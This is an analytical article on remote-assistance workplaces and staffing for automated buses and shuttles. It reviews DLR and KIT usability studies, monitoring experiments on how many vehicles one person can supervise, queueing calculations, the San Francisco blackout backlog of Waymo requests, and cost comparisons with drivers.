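A good set of commands helps little if the operator misses the request or misreads the street. DLR has tested its seven-screen workplace as a clickable prototype and as a full installation. Participants liked both, and they dealt with requests quickly in the full installation. Neither study reports whether anyone cleared a shuttle to proceed when it should have stayed where it was.

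### Twelve professionals and a prototype

Kettwich and colleagues recruited 13 men from German public transport control centres and excluded one because of irregularities during his session. The other twelve were between 25 and 64 years old and had at least four years' experience. Each spent about 75 minutes exploring the prototype, solving three tasks in random order, filling in questionnaires and giving an interview.

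In the clearance task, a shuttle reports an obstacle that does not appear on the cameras. In another task, a fault limits how far the shuttle can steer, so the operator sets waypoints to the nearest car park, avoids sharp turns, informs the passengers and calls an engineer. In the remaining task, a suitcase blocks the door and the operator asks the passengers over the intercom to move it.

The researchers had set seven criteria for a good workplace. For most of these criteria, they tested whether the average rating was significantly better than the scale's midpoint.

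| Criterion | Average rating | Significantly better than the middle? |
|---|---:|---|
| Useful features | 4.57 of 5 | Yes |
| Important information | 4.43 of 5 | No test reported |
| Situation awareness | 2.98 to 3.18 of 5, depending on the task | No |
| Usability | 5.51 of 7 | Yes |
| Acceptance after the tasks | 4.02 of 5 | Yes |
| Attention directed to the right information | 3.51 to 4.34 of 5 | In two of the three tasks |
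| Workload (low is good) | 3.47 to 6.04 of 21 | Yes |

Kettwich and colleagues consider all seven criteria fulfilled. This is doubtful for situation awareness, since their criterion requires a high level and the ratings were in the middle of the scale. They suspect that these ratings were due to the unfinished prototype, which showed still images instead of video, rather than to the concept. They also argue that participants who could predict what would happen next must have understood the situation. That argument holds for the steering fault and the suitcase, but for the clearance task the prediction rating was only 3.21 out of 5, which is not significantly above the middle.

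According to the text, attention scores were significantly above the middle of the scale in all three tasks, but the accompanying table contradicts this. It gives p = 0.08 for the overall attention score in the clearance task and p = 0.11 for how well the screens presented information, and researchers usually call a result significant only if p is below 0.05. The discussion is worded more cautiously and emphasises the other two tasks.

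Clearance also caused the highest workload of the three tasks, although the workload was still low. With twelve participants, these differences may be due to chance, and the researchers did not test them. But people could plausibly find it harder to be sure that a road is empty than that a suitcase is in a doorway. This would matter because clearances will probably be common.

The scores for situation awareness are also odd, because the suitcase task has the lowest although it did best on workload, attention and prediction. The published figures seem to fit a plain average of all the ratings, in which a low demand on attention lowers the score. In the formula from DLR's later study, a low demand raises it. If the researchers did use a plain average, the mediocre result is weak evidence of how well the professionals understood the street.

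### What the professionals wanted changed

The interviews were more informative than the scores. The table lists what at least two of the professionals said was missing. Apparently, only the professionals who named an item rated its importance.

| Missing or unsatisfactory | Professionals | Importance (1 to 5) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Colour-coded priority for requests | 3 | 5.00 |
| Exact position with street names and house numbers | 2 | 5.00 |
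| Visual highlighting of new requests | 3 | 4.67 |
| Sound for new requests | 2 | 4.50 |
| Clearer line for the shuttle's path | 2 | 4.50 |
| Focus on relevant information about the fault | 2 | 4.50 |
| Fewer screens overall | 2 | 4.50 |
| Number of passengers | 4 | 4.25 |
| Cameras that turn or zoom | 3 | 4.00 |
| All video on one monitor | 2 | 4.00 |
| Camera showing the shuttle from outside | 2 | 3.50 |
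| Map layers for infrastructure, such as cameras at stops | 2 | 3.00 |

Besides the single click for opening requests and a better checklist, three professionals wanted the software to sort requests into categories. Two asked for a record of the checks, and two wanted possible ways around an obstacle to be marked on the touchscreen.

Several of these wishes are about noticing requests and deciding which to answer first. Participants handled only one request at a time during the test, so these wishes probably come from their everyday work. This is a good reason to include people with this experience in a test, even one with so few participants.

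### Thirty-four engineers with a second task

For the laboratory study, Schrank and colleagues recruited people with the kind of technical degree that German law requires of a Technical Supervisor. Of the 41 participants, 34 provided complete data. They were 23 to 31 years old, four were women, and 28 had never used a highly automated vehicle. They explored the workplace for five to ten minutes, and the experimenter then guided them through each task.

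The participants cleared a shuttle to drive through the puddle, set waypoints around a parked vehicle and chose a new route at a closed road. They did each task once without distraction and twice while comparing spoken digits, with one easier and one harder version of the comparison, as in DLR's workload measurements. Comparing digits simulated other demands on an operator, such as a request from a second vehicle.

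| Task | Digits | Time to accept (s) | Time to complete (s) | Workload (1 to 21) | Situation awareness (−5 to 13) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Puddle | None | 7.1 | 33.4 | 6.4 | 7.8 |
| Puddle | Easier | 6.2 | 29.4 | 8.5 | 7.2 |
| Puddle | Harder | 6.2 | 34.0 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Parked vehicle | None | 7.6 | 50.8 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Parked vehicle | Easier | 6.2 | 47.2 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| Parked vehicle | Harder | 6.2 | 54.3 | 10.3 | 6.1 |
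| Closed road | None | 6.4 | 46.3 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Closed road | Easier | 6.3 | 45.3 | 8.8 | 7.2 |
| Closed road | Harder | 5.9 | 54.1 | 10.6 | 5.9 |

The digits had no significant effect on how quickly participants accepted a request. Accepting takes little thought, since it is the same click every time. The puddle task took significantly less time than the other two because it needed only a clearance.

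Workload rose significantly with each version of the digit task, but stayed just below the middle of the scale even in the harder version. Participants got about 28 of 30 comparisons right in that version. The study therefore shows how people cope with moderate extra load at this workplace, but not when an operator becomes overloaded.

Situation awareness fell significantly with the harder digits but not with the easier ones. Schrank and colleagues conclude that operators should concentrate on one request while they are working on it. The advice is sensible, but the situation awareness score is weak evidence for it, because a second task can lower the score simply by demanding attention.

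At the end, participants gave the workplace an average usability score of 76.25 out of 100. The benchmark cited by Schrank and colleagues equates an average of 72.8 with "good" and 85.6 with "excellent". Results were less favourable on another questionnaire, where 0 is neutral, with 0.63 for practical quality and 0.14 for the emotional side of using the system. The researchers explain that they deliberately put function before enjoyment.

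### Why the easier digits seemed to save time

Averaged over the three tasks, participants took 6.8 seconds longer to finish with the harder digits than with the easier ones, a significant difference. Compared with working without digits, they were 2.9 seconds faster with the easier digits and 3.9 seconds slower with the harder ones, but neither of these differences was significant.

The most likely explanation is practice. Everyone did the tasks without digits first, when the workplace was still new to them, so they had already practised each task by the time the digits were added. With the easier digits, practice apparently sped them up more than the digits slowed them down. If practice saved five seconds, for example, the harder digits added about nine seconds rather than the measured four. Practice distorts the comparison between easier and harder digits much less, because half the participants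 had the easier digits first and half had the harder ones first.

Participants took longer with the harder digits than with the easier ones. Schrank and colleagues write that participants took longer the more load they had, but this is true only of that step.

Another possible explanation is that participants with a second task saved time by looking at the video less carefully. Completion times alone cannot show whether they were faster because of practice or because they took less care.

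### Eighteen people at a smaller workplace

In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml tested a simpler workplace at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). It has a video screen at the top, a screen with vehicle data below it and a touchscreen with a pen at the bottom. Eighteen participants aged 19 to 35 watched recordings of six real traffic situations, filmed on a rainy day. They solved each one in three ways: classifying the obstacle, drawing a path and setting waypoints.

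| Average result | Classifying | Drawing | Waypoints |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Time from accepting to submitting | 28.1 s | 33.6 s | 36.3 s |
| Workload (1 to 21) | 5.0 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| User experience (1 to 7, high is good) | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 |

Classifying caused participants significantly less workload than either of the other methods, and they rated drawing significantly higher than waypoints. Times did not differ significantly. The abstract's claim that there were no significant differences in workload or usability is wrong.

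The times fell over the 18 trials, which supports the idea that practice also affected DLR's results. Practice distorted the comparison of methods less in Karlsruhe, because the researchers randomised their order.

Participants liked waypoints least, but Nick and colleagues go too far in recommending that they be abandoned. Participants found waypoints unclear, perhaps because the interface did not specify how many points to set or how far apart. The researchers themselves calculated that a study of this kind needs at least 36 people. In Colley and colleagues' roadworks experiment, workload was lower with waypoints than with drawing, though participants drew with a mouse, and drawing with a pen is probably much easier.

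The researchers left out one of the ten usability questions, so the maximum score was 90 instead of 100. Their score of 66.76 is therefore about 74 on the usual scale, almost the same as DLR's. Nick and colleagues interpret the acceptance ratings of about 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 5 as poor. However, Schrank and colleagues describe the original questionnaire as running from 1 for "useful" to 5 for "useless". If the Karlsruhe team kept that numbering, 2.1 is a good rating, which would fit the usability score better.

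Everyone in the Karlsruhe test rated the front view 7 out of 7 for relevance. Passenger information received 1.18, although DLR's professionals missed it more often than any other information. None of the test's six situations required it, and people can judge information only by the tasks a test gives them, so this result is not a good reason for a bus company to remove the passenger display.

Cameras tracked which screens the participants looked at, but the paper reports no results from this. It also doesn't report whether a vehicle could safely have followed the paths the participants drew.

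DLR's later work examines more than whether people like the screens. Walocha and colleagues looked at errors as well as times. In *User-Centered Development and Evaluation of an Adaptive and Modular Human-Machine Interface*, Schrank suggests plans that link requests to the operator's tasks and the display functions that would help. An adaptive interface could use these plans to change what it shows according to the situation or the operator's state. The situation is the better starting point because the vehicle already reports it, while body signals are not yet a reliable guide to an operator's workload.

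### Months on board a shuttle

Hardly anyone has worked at a remote workplace long enough to know what becomes annoying or painful after six months. Operators on board automated shuttles have comparable experience. For *Aiding Automated Shuttles with Their Driving Tasks as an On-Board Operator*, Schrank, Kettwich and Oehl (2024) questioned nine of them in October 2021, three from each of three services in and around Hamburg. The operators watched the traffic, gave clearances and steered manually when the automation could not continue.

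| Average result | HafenCity | Bergedorf | Lauenburg |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experience in the job (months) | 8 | 6 | 29 |
| Manual interventions per hour | 6.4 | 30.0 | 22.7 |
| Ergonomics (1 to 5) | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Transparency of the system (1 to 5) | 1.7 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.7 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Acceptance (−2 to 2) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The interventions come from an earlier study in which researchers accompanied 32 rides. The other figures come from the operators themselves.

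The interviews produced 87 statements about the workplace, of which 65 were negative and 13 positive. Of the 41 statements about ergonomics, 40 were negative. The projects had added the operator's equipment to shuttles whose designers had not planned for an operator. Operators stood throughout the ride because they could not see all the traffic from a passenger seat. One operator compared the frequent turning between displays to a ballet performance. Another often hit the emergency button by accident with an elbow or shoulder.

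A laboratory session is unlikely to reveal such problems, because an operator may work for more than an hour before hitting a button with an elbow, and longer before getting a sore back. Operators also need time to learn the system. One took three months, while the engineers in DLR's laboratory had less than an hour's instruction before the researchers started measuring.

Some of the complaints do not apply to a control centre, where operators can sit down and don't have a control box hanging from their necks, but accidental button presses and unexplained stops can happen there too. The operators in Lauenburg trusted the system most and found it easiest to see what the shuttle was doing and why. They also had by far the most experience, so familiarity may explain the difference, but three people per service are too few to tell.

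The operators also wanted feedback. One complained that nobody passed on the manufacturer's answers about incidents, so operators did not learn what had caused an error or how to avoid it. A control centre could provide this feedback without changing the interface. It would be particularly useful there because a remote operator usually disconnects once the bus is moving again and may never find out whether their decision was good.

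### Do results from trucks and trains carry over?

In *Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles* (Andersson, Rizgary and colleagues, 2023), 15 employees of the truck manufacturer Scania oversaw ten simulated trucks travelling between two freight hubs. They tried to keep the trucks evenly spaced and dealt with five events, including a bathtub on the road and a puddle that the sensors could not interpret.

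Several participants missed alerts, even though each alert appeared in three places on the screen and came with a sound. DLR's participants accepted requests within eight seconds on average, but they had no fleet to manage, so the missed alerts are probably a better guide to a control centre where the operator also handles dispatching. The problem of missed alerts should carry over to buses, since it depends on the operator's attention and not on what the vehicle is carrying. Some participants also reported boredom within an hour and a half, and that should carry over too.

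The Scania employees who took part preferred a diagram of the time gaps between trucks to a map. The diagram would suit a bus line well, because dispatchers also try to keep buses evenly spaced, and a short distance on a map can mean a long delay in slow traffic. Unlike trucks, however, buses have passengers who call the control centre. Most of the participants also developed automated or remotely operated vehicles, so they knew much more about the technology than a typical dispatcher.

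In *Remote control concept for automated trains as a fallback system* by Cogan and Milius, the operator drives a train by remote control after its automation has failed. Trains need no steering, so the results for the controls are of little use for buses, but the comparison between groups is more relevant. Train drivers viewed the system more conservatively than signallers and students did, which suggests that tests with students may give overly favourable results.

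DLR's figures do not show this difference. The engineers rated their acceptance of the workplace at 1.02 on a scale from −2 to 2, which corresponds to 4.02 on a scale from 1 to 5, the same rating that the control-centre professionals gave. But the engineers tried a more finished version, so they may still have been easier to please.

### How far the evidence goes

DLR's two studies do not report wrong decisions, which is their most serious gap. In the laboratory study, the right response was always to help the shuttle continue. Participants saw the puddle several times, and it was always harmless. Someone who gave clearance without looking at the video would have achieved excellent times. In the earlier study, Kettwich and colleagues asked participants after each task what had caused the problem and how to solve it, which was a good test of understanding, but the paper does not report how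 many answered correctly.

The tasks were also routine. Schrank and colleagues argue that people have to master basic tasks before difficult ones, and that research should follow the same order. This is a good reason to start with the puddle. But the results apply only to routine work, as the researchers acknowledge, and the difficult cases are more important for safety.

The researchers give convincing reasons for using a digit task, even though no operator has to memorise digits. The task lets them increase the load in measured steps, and participants listened to the digits while looking at the screens. A real second task that also required looking at the screens would probably interfere more, so the measured effect is likely to be a lower limit.

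Schrank and colleagues also defend measuring how long operators take, although German law does not allow the operator's help to be time-critical. They argue that remote assistance must be quick to be affordable. That is true, but measuring time without also measuring errors can reward working fast at the expense of accuracy.

The paper defends its sample of four women among 34 participants as realistic, because women made up just 12.5% of Germany's electrical engineering graduates in 2020. That justifies the share of women, but not the participants' youth and inexperience. Nobody was older than 31, and nobody had completed a manufacturer's training. German law also allows assistants without a degree to clear manoeuvres, and a 58-year-old former bus driver might judge the traffic situation better than a young engineer but take longer to find the right window on the screen.

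DLR has not published a comparison of its workplace with another one either. Kettwich and colleagues compared the ratings with the middle of each scale, which is a low standard, and recommended testing several designs against each other. Schrank and colleagues say they used a single design because, to their knowledge, no other workplace for remote assistance had been published. They could still have built a simple alternative, such as two monitors with a video image and a list of requests. Without such a comparison, the score of 76.25 shows that people can work comfortably with seven screens, but not whether they need that many.

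### A test that would show safety

A better test would include requests that the operator ought to refuse. One puddle might contain only a reflection, while another hides an open manhole. A parked van might be empty in one scene and about to pull out in the next. Researchers could then count two kinds of error:

- Dangerous clearances: the share of unsafe scenes in which the operator lets the bus continue.
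- Unnecessary refusals: the share of safe scenes in which the operator keeps it waiting.

Researchers need to count both dangerous clearances and unnecessary refusals, because an operator who refused everything would never give a dangerous clearance but would stop the service. A similar approach has already worked for monitoring. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, mixed stops that needed help with stops that did not, so they could count unnecessary interventions.

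The test would have to be large, because dangerous clearances should be rare. If *n* independent decisions contain no error, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. DLR's 34 participants solved nine tasks each, or 306 altogether. Even if every task had shown an unsafe scene and nobody had made a mistake, the true error rate could still have been almost 1%. If 40 participants each judged 15 unsafe scenes without error, those 600 decisions would lower this limit to 0.5%. The real uncertainty would be somewhat greater, because decisions by the same person are not fully independent.

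The participants should include control-centre staff and former bus drivers as well as engineers. They should train until they stop getting faster, so that practice does not distort the results. Each would then work full shifts at DLR's workplace and at a simpler one, with half the participants starting at each. The shifts should include long quiet periods followed by difficult requests, since Walocha and colleagues found that performance was worst when tasks were both rare and complex. An intercom call from a worried passenger while the operator is studying the video could replace the digits.

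To measure situation awareness directly, the researchers could occasionally blank the screens and ask operators what had been on them, such as where the nearest pedestrian was or whether the oncoming car was slowing down.

The result also needs a baseline, which experienced bus drivers could provide by judging the same scenes from the driver's seat of a stationary bus on a test track. If remote operators give dangerous clearances no more often than these drivers would, that gives a transport company a much stronger case for removing the driver than any usability score could.

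Unsafe scenes would still be far more common in the test than in service, so participants would be unusually suspicious. A second stage could therefore use a trial bus with a safety driver on board. Whenever the bus requests help, control centre staff would record their decision, but the bus would act only on the safety driver's decision. Researchers could then examine every case in which the two disagreed. This would take months, but the requests would come from a real bus, and a wrong decision by the control centre staff would not put anyone in danger.

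## How many vehicles can one person supervise?

A company that promises one operator for 30 buses may mean that the operator watches all 30, or that the operator responds when any of the 30 sends a request for help. Attention limits how many buses a person can watch, because any of them may get stuck at any moment. An operator who only answers requests can ignore a bus until it sends one, so the limit depends on how often requests arrive, how long each one takes to handle and how many colleagues share the work.

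Bogg, Birrell, Medojevic and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, report that some proposed commercial models have more than 30 vehicles per operator. They see a widening gap between what companies want and what may be appropriate. Whether 30 is too many depends on which of the two jobs the company intends the operator to do.

### Watching three to nine vehicles

Estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from two to 12. Bogg and Birrell attribute much of this spread to earlier experiments in which participants had to help the vehicles as well as watch them, so the number they could supervise depended on how long the help took. The 24 participants in Bogg and Birrell's own study, *Overloaded underloaded or in control*, only watched. They were experienced drivers with little experience of monitoring, according to Coventry University's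 *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025).

Each participant sat in front of a 50-inch screen divided into equal sections, one per vehicle, and completed four 15-minute trials with three, five, seven and nine vehicles. Each section played a video of a drive around a simulated Coventry. The vehicles sometimes stopped for about 20 seconds, for example at traffic lights. Roughly once every ten minutes, each vehicle made a longer stop meant to make the participant intervene. It might request help, stay put after the light had turned green, or stop with no reason given. With nine vehicles, this meant one such stop about every 67 seconds. Participants had to spot the vehicles in trouble and assign them to an imaginary colleague.

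Situation awareness was highest with five vehicles, and participants monitored best with five to seven. With only three, they tended to micromanage, mistaking ordinary stops for problems and calling a colleague unnecessarily. Responses took 13 seconds on average.

According to the paper's abstract, people could handle temporary surges to nine vehicles "without significant performance degradation", but according to the university's press release, performance with nine "dropped considerably". Both may be true, since a clear drop in the average can fail to reach statistical significance with 24 people. A control centre would be wise to plan for no more than seven vehicles per person and to treat nine as an emergency.

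It is uncertain whether one person could supervise even seven vehicles for a real shift. The participants watched for 15 minutes at a time and had plenty to do. A reliable bus might get stuck only once in several hours, which would reduce the workload but make it harder to stay attentive, as in the 40-minute simulator drives. The experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger.

### An alert that held people back

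The same experiment also tested a visual alert, and Bogg and Birrell analysed the results in 2026. Each video had a coloured border. Green meant the vehicle was moving, and red meant it could not determine whether it would be able to continue. After ten seconds at a standstill, the border could turn amber, which meant the vehicle had stopped, probably only briefly. A timer showed how long it had been stationary, and a text message gave the reason.

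In each trial, the researchers withheld the amber alert for one vehicle's final stop, although the vehicle stood still for much longer than ten seconds. Half of these stops should have prompted an intervention, and the rest were ordinary.

Participants intervened more often without the alert, both at the stops that should prompt an intervention (p = 0.004) and at the ordinary ones (p = 0.002), although Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more problems without it. The amber alert probably reassured participants by suggesting that the vehicle was aware of its situation. At a traffic light, this reassurance saves a colleague from an unnecessary call, but if the vehicle has misidentified why it stopped, it may be left stranded. The stop without the alert always came last, so practice or tiredness may also have contributed.

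The vehicle's text messages had the strongest effect. Participants sent help in 92% of cases when a vehicle asked for it, and left the vehicle alone in 94% of cases when it did not ask. In a control centre with 50 requests an hour, failing to act on 8% of them would leave four unanswered every hour. Some participants may have been slow, since the stops meant to prompt them lasted only 51 seconds on average. In a real control centre, a request should stay on the screen until someone answers it.

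The most useful result for buses, which stop for passengers all day, is that 54% of unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting on or off. Participants were more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still, and these stops were the longest of the ordinary ones, averaging 45 seconds. Participants suggested adding interior video or progress messages. A message such as "ramp out, passenger boarding" would probably prevent many unnecessary interventions.

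Bogg and Birrell also suggest that a vehicle should confirm when everything is going to plan and send no message when it is unsure. This seems risky, because a vehicle that has lost its connection sends no message either. Participants followed explicit messages closely, so it would be safer for an unsure vehicle to send a message such as "cause of stop unknown, please check".

### How long does a bus wait for an answer?

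If supervisors respond to vehicles' requests for help, nobody has to watch seven videos. Waymo states that its remote assistance agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle, and German law does not require continuous monitoring. Planners then need to work out how many people must be on duty for a bus to get an answer soon enough.

Call centres have the same problem, and many use a formula called Erlang C to solve it. As an assumed example, a fleet has 100 vehicles, each vehicle requests help once every two hours, and each request occupies an operator for three minutes on average. Three minutes is longer than participants needed in DLR's laboratory, which leaves time to speak to passengers and watch the bus drive on.

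With three operators, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Work out the load. The fleet sends 50 requests an hour, which at three minutes each make 150 minutes of work. On average, 2.5 operators are therefore busy.
2. Work out how often all three are busy. The formula gives each possible number of requests in the system a weight. The weight is 1 for no requests, 2.5 for one and 2.5² ÷ 2 = 3.125 for two. For three or more together, it is 2.5³ ÷ 6 × 3 ÷ (3 − 2.5) = 15.625. The weights add up to 22.25, so all operators are busy 15.625 ÷ 22.25 = 70% of the time, and 70% of requests have to wait.
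3. Work out the mean wait. Multiply that 70% by the three minutes per request and divide by the spare capacity, which is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 operators. The result is 4.2 minutes.

| Operators on duty | Share of time each is busy | Requests that have to wait | Mean wait | Requests waiting over 2 minutes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 83% | 70% | 4 min 13 s | 50% |
| 4 | 63% | 32% | 38 s | 12% |
| 5 | 50% | 13% | 9 s | 2% |

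The mean wait includes requests that an operator answers at once. A fourth operator adds a third to the wage bill and cuts the mean wait by 85%. The wait falls so much because requests arrive at random and sometimes bunch together, and operators cannot use earlier idle time to answer them. With three operators, half the buses wait more than two minutes, but a manager might still conclude that three are enough because they are idle for a sixth of their shift.

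The average wait also depends on handling time. If a slow menu or an awkward handover lengthens each request from three minutes to four, buses wait almost four minutes on average with four operators, which is nearly as bad as losing one of the four.

If requests double, the fleet sends 100 an hour, but four operators can deal with only 80. In the formula, the queue then grows without end. In reality, a stopped bus sends no further requests, so the queue would level off, but only once about 20 of the 100 buses were standing still. Five operators could deal with exactly 100 requests an hour, which would leave no spare capacity to clear a backlog. Six would reduce the mean wait to about 1 minute 46 seconds.

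The example also shows why no single ratio is right. Four operators for 100 buses and one operator for 25 buses are both one to 25, but the average wait is 38 seconds with four operators and five minutes with one, because a lone operator has no colleague to take a second request that arrives during the first. This gives small towns another reason to share operators. Having one person handle several requests at once is a poor substitute for sharing, since workload in the ROADS experiment rose with every additional vehicle.

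### When many vehicles call at once

Erlang's formula assumes that buses request help independently of one another. A blackout, a storm or a closed road stops many vehicles for the same reason, so the formula is most misleading when the control centre is busiest. Suppose 30 of the 100 buses reach dark traffic lights within the same minute and all ask for help. If each request takes three minutes, four operators reach the last buses after 21 minutes and the average wait is almost ten minutes, even if no other requests arrive in the meantime.

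Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut off power to about a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Its robotaxis treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but occasionally ask a person to confirm that they should proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in a "concentrated spike" that created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to congestion in some places.

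Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told a city hearing that the cars coped well at first, according to The Voice of San Francisco. As the blackout continued into the evening, they met more dark junctions and made more checks, which eventually overloaded remote assistance.

Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that city officials cited Waymo data on nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives the figure as more than 1,500 robotaxis. The figure more plausibly counts stoppages, because 1,500 separate cars would be half of Waymo's national fleet. Waymo knew of 62 cases in which its roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve a car, and two more in which first responders moved one.

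The overload also delayed calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. City dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. A control centre needs separate staff for that line and for the queue of vehicles. Since July 2026, a California law passed in 2024 has required companies to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

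Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, according to Fortune (2025). The distinction is not clear-cut, because Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, out of caution, and later admitted that they needed to match its current scale. Checks that cause no problems with 50 cars can overwhelm a control centre when thousands of cars use them. Koopman's point still holds, since anyone planning the staffing could have asked what would happen if every traffic light in a district failed.

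A blocked vehicle can also hold up others, which then generate further requests. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society has pointed to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Operators may have to move the cars in such a jam in a particular order. If each request is handled separately, an operator could be working on a car at the back that cannot move until a colleague has dealt with the one in front.

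Automated vehicles have stopped in groups in other incidents too. In 2023, ten robotaxis stopped together in North Beach. Tandon and colleagues report that several vehicles pulled over as a precaution during severe weather in Austin in 2024 and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. A bus line is even more exposed to this problem, since every bus on it reaches the same dark junction.

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of questions its cars send to remote staff. It gave the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. This helps more than hiring a few extra people would, provided the cars cross safely. The company also revised its emergency procedures and said that it had improved staffing for major incidents, but its representative at the hearing could not say how many people it had added. According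 to the county transport authority, SFCTA, city officials and Waymo agreed that first responders had been removing too many disabled vehicles.

The robotaxi company Zoox tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, calls in more staff, moves work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Waymo likewise paused its service during the blackout and sent cars back to their depots in waves. A bus company can also hold buses at their stops, but this strands people along the whole line, perhaps late at night in an unlit district. Before removing its drivers, the company should therefore decide which lines it would suspend first and how it would get passengers home.

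### What companies disclose about their staff

Aurora and six other American companies described their remote staff to Senator Markey in February and March 2026. The companies use different job titles, and only Waymo gave a number.

| Company | Service | Remote staff | Where they work | Number disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Robotaxis | Remote assistance agents, including an event response team | Arizona, Michigan, two cities in the Philippines | About 70 on duty at any time |
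| Zoox | Robotaxis | "TeleGuidance tacticians" | Several centres in the US | None |
| Tesla | Robotaxis | Remote assistance operators, who may drive as a last resort | Austin and Palo Alto | None |
| Motional | Robotaxis | Remote vehicle assistance agents | Las Vegas | None |
| May Mobility | Transport for cities and transit authorities | Remote assistance agents | Ann Arbor, Michigan | "Relatively small number" |
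| Nuro | Automated driving technology | Remote assistants | US | None |
| Aurora | Trucks | Remote assistance specialists | Coppell (Texas) and Pittsburgh | None |

Motional says it does not use "remote assistance operators" because its agents do not operate the vehicle. If a regulator asked every company for its ratio of operators to vehicles, a company with many agents could therefore truthfully answer zero.

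Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, so one agent was on duty for every 43. These agents answer questions and do not watch the cars, so the figure is less comparable to Bogg and Birrell's seven than Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) suggests by describing them as "overseeing" the fleet. The number of active cars per agent is also lower than 43, because not every car is on the road at the same time. Waymo treats its exact ratios as confidential.

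Waymo's figure of 70 is for remote operators on duty, although KQED reports that the company "employs" 70. Keeping 70 posts filled day and night takes at least 294 people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays, illness and training. The figure of 70 may also be out of date. Waymo was deploying cars to 15 American cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), compared with six in February.

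About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and Senator Edward J. Markey's office found no other company in its investigation with remote operators abroad. Jain said at the San Francisco hearing that the agents' location had made no difference during the blackout. This is plausible for the length of the queue, because an agent in the Philippines can answer a question about a dark traffic light as quickly as one in Michigan. But only the American event response team handles collisions and contact with the police, and Waymo assigns each request to someone certified for that type, so fewer than 70 people can do the most urgent work in a citywide emergency. Dividing staff by qualification has the same effect on waiting times as dividing them among small towns.

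Figures for buses are harder to find, and May Mobility comes closest to public transport. Most of its agents work from 9:45 to 18:00, with an earlier shift available from 7:45. These hours would not cover the last bus in most cities. Agents take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, as well as lunch. With those breaks, a centre needs nearly five people on shift to keep four at their desks. Aurora's trucks drive around the clock, and its specialists work 12-hour shifts for three or four days at a time. A transport company comparing quotes from service providers should ask how many people are at their desks at the busiest and quietest hours.

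### Does the control centre cost more than the driver?

Wolmar compares the driver's £75,000 a year, for a 12-hour day, with the cost of the sensors and the supervising team, but gives no figure for either of these. His example is a trial in Cambridge, where three electric buses connect park-and-ride sites with a medical campus and still have someone in the driving seat. An earlier service across the Forth in Scotland ended after its funding ran out and few passengers used it.

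Others expect the opposite. In wealthy countries, the driver accounts for most of the cost of running a bus, according to Human Transit's *A Next Step for Autonomous Buses?* (2023), so without drivers the same budget could in theory pay for far more buses. The transport consultancy Steer argues in *The cost of driverless buses* that a driverless bus could cost twice as much as a conventional one and still pay for itself in a few years.

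Wolmar's own figure can be used to test part of the dispute. If a remote operator costs as much as a driver, staffing one desk for 12 hours a day costs £75,000 a year.

| Buses per operator | Cost of operator per bus and year | Left over from the driver's £75,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | £75,000 | £0 |
| 3 | £25,000 | £50,000 |
| 5 | £15,000 | £60,000 |
| 10 | £7,500 | £67,500 |
| 25 | £3,000 | £72,000 |
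| 30 | £2,500 | £72,500 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few buses assigned to each operator. Going from one bus per operator to five saves £60,000 per bus, while going from ten to 30 saves only £5,000. A company therefore has little financial reason to push its operators towards 30 buses each and would do better to pay for reserve staff. Doubling the staff in the queueing example from four to eight would cost another £3,000 per bus per year and would let the centre cope with twice the usual number of requests. Even a system that requires constant watching, with five buses per person, would still save most of the driver's wages.

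The price of the equipment matters more. If a conventional electric bus costs £400,000 and the driverless version £800,000, the extra £400,000 takes about five and a half years to recover with 25 buses per operator, not counting interest or sensor upkeep. If the buses run 18 hours a day and wage costs rise in proportion, it takes less than four years. Steer's "few years" is therefore possible for a large fleet that runs from early morning until late at night. Wolmar's 12-hour day makes the case look worse than it would be on a busy city line.

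For three buses, Wolmar is probably right. One operator could handle the workload but would need a colleague for breaks and emergencies. With two people on duty, supervision costs £50,000 per bus and leaves £25,000 a year for the equipment, which would then take 16 years to pay for itself. A small bus company could avoid this by sharing a control centre with others.

The calculation leaves out several costs that do not fall as quickly when the fleet grows. Staff have to drive out to broken-down buses, and a dispatcher still has to run the service. The company also has to pay for the network connection and probably for software licences. Wolmar adds fare evasion and antisocial behaviour, because nobody on board checks tickets or deters troublemakers. Waymo describes its remote agents as a relatively small portion of the staff who support its fleet, so the 70 people on duty are a poor guide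 to the total cost.

An attendant on board, as in Stavanger, cancels the saving if the job pays as much as driving. In *Self-driving buses*, Leunig nevertheless favours a conductor. Passengers could board without queueing to pay, and the conductor could watch over them, which a driver can hardly do while driving. He expects running costs to stay about the same and the benefit to come from faster, safer buses that attract more people.

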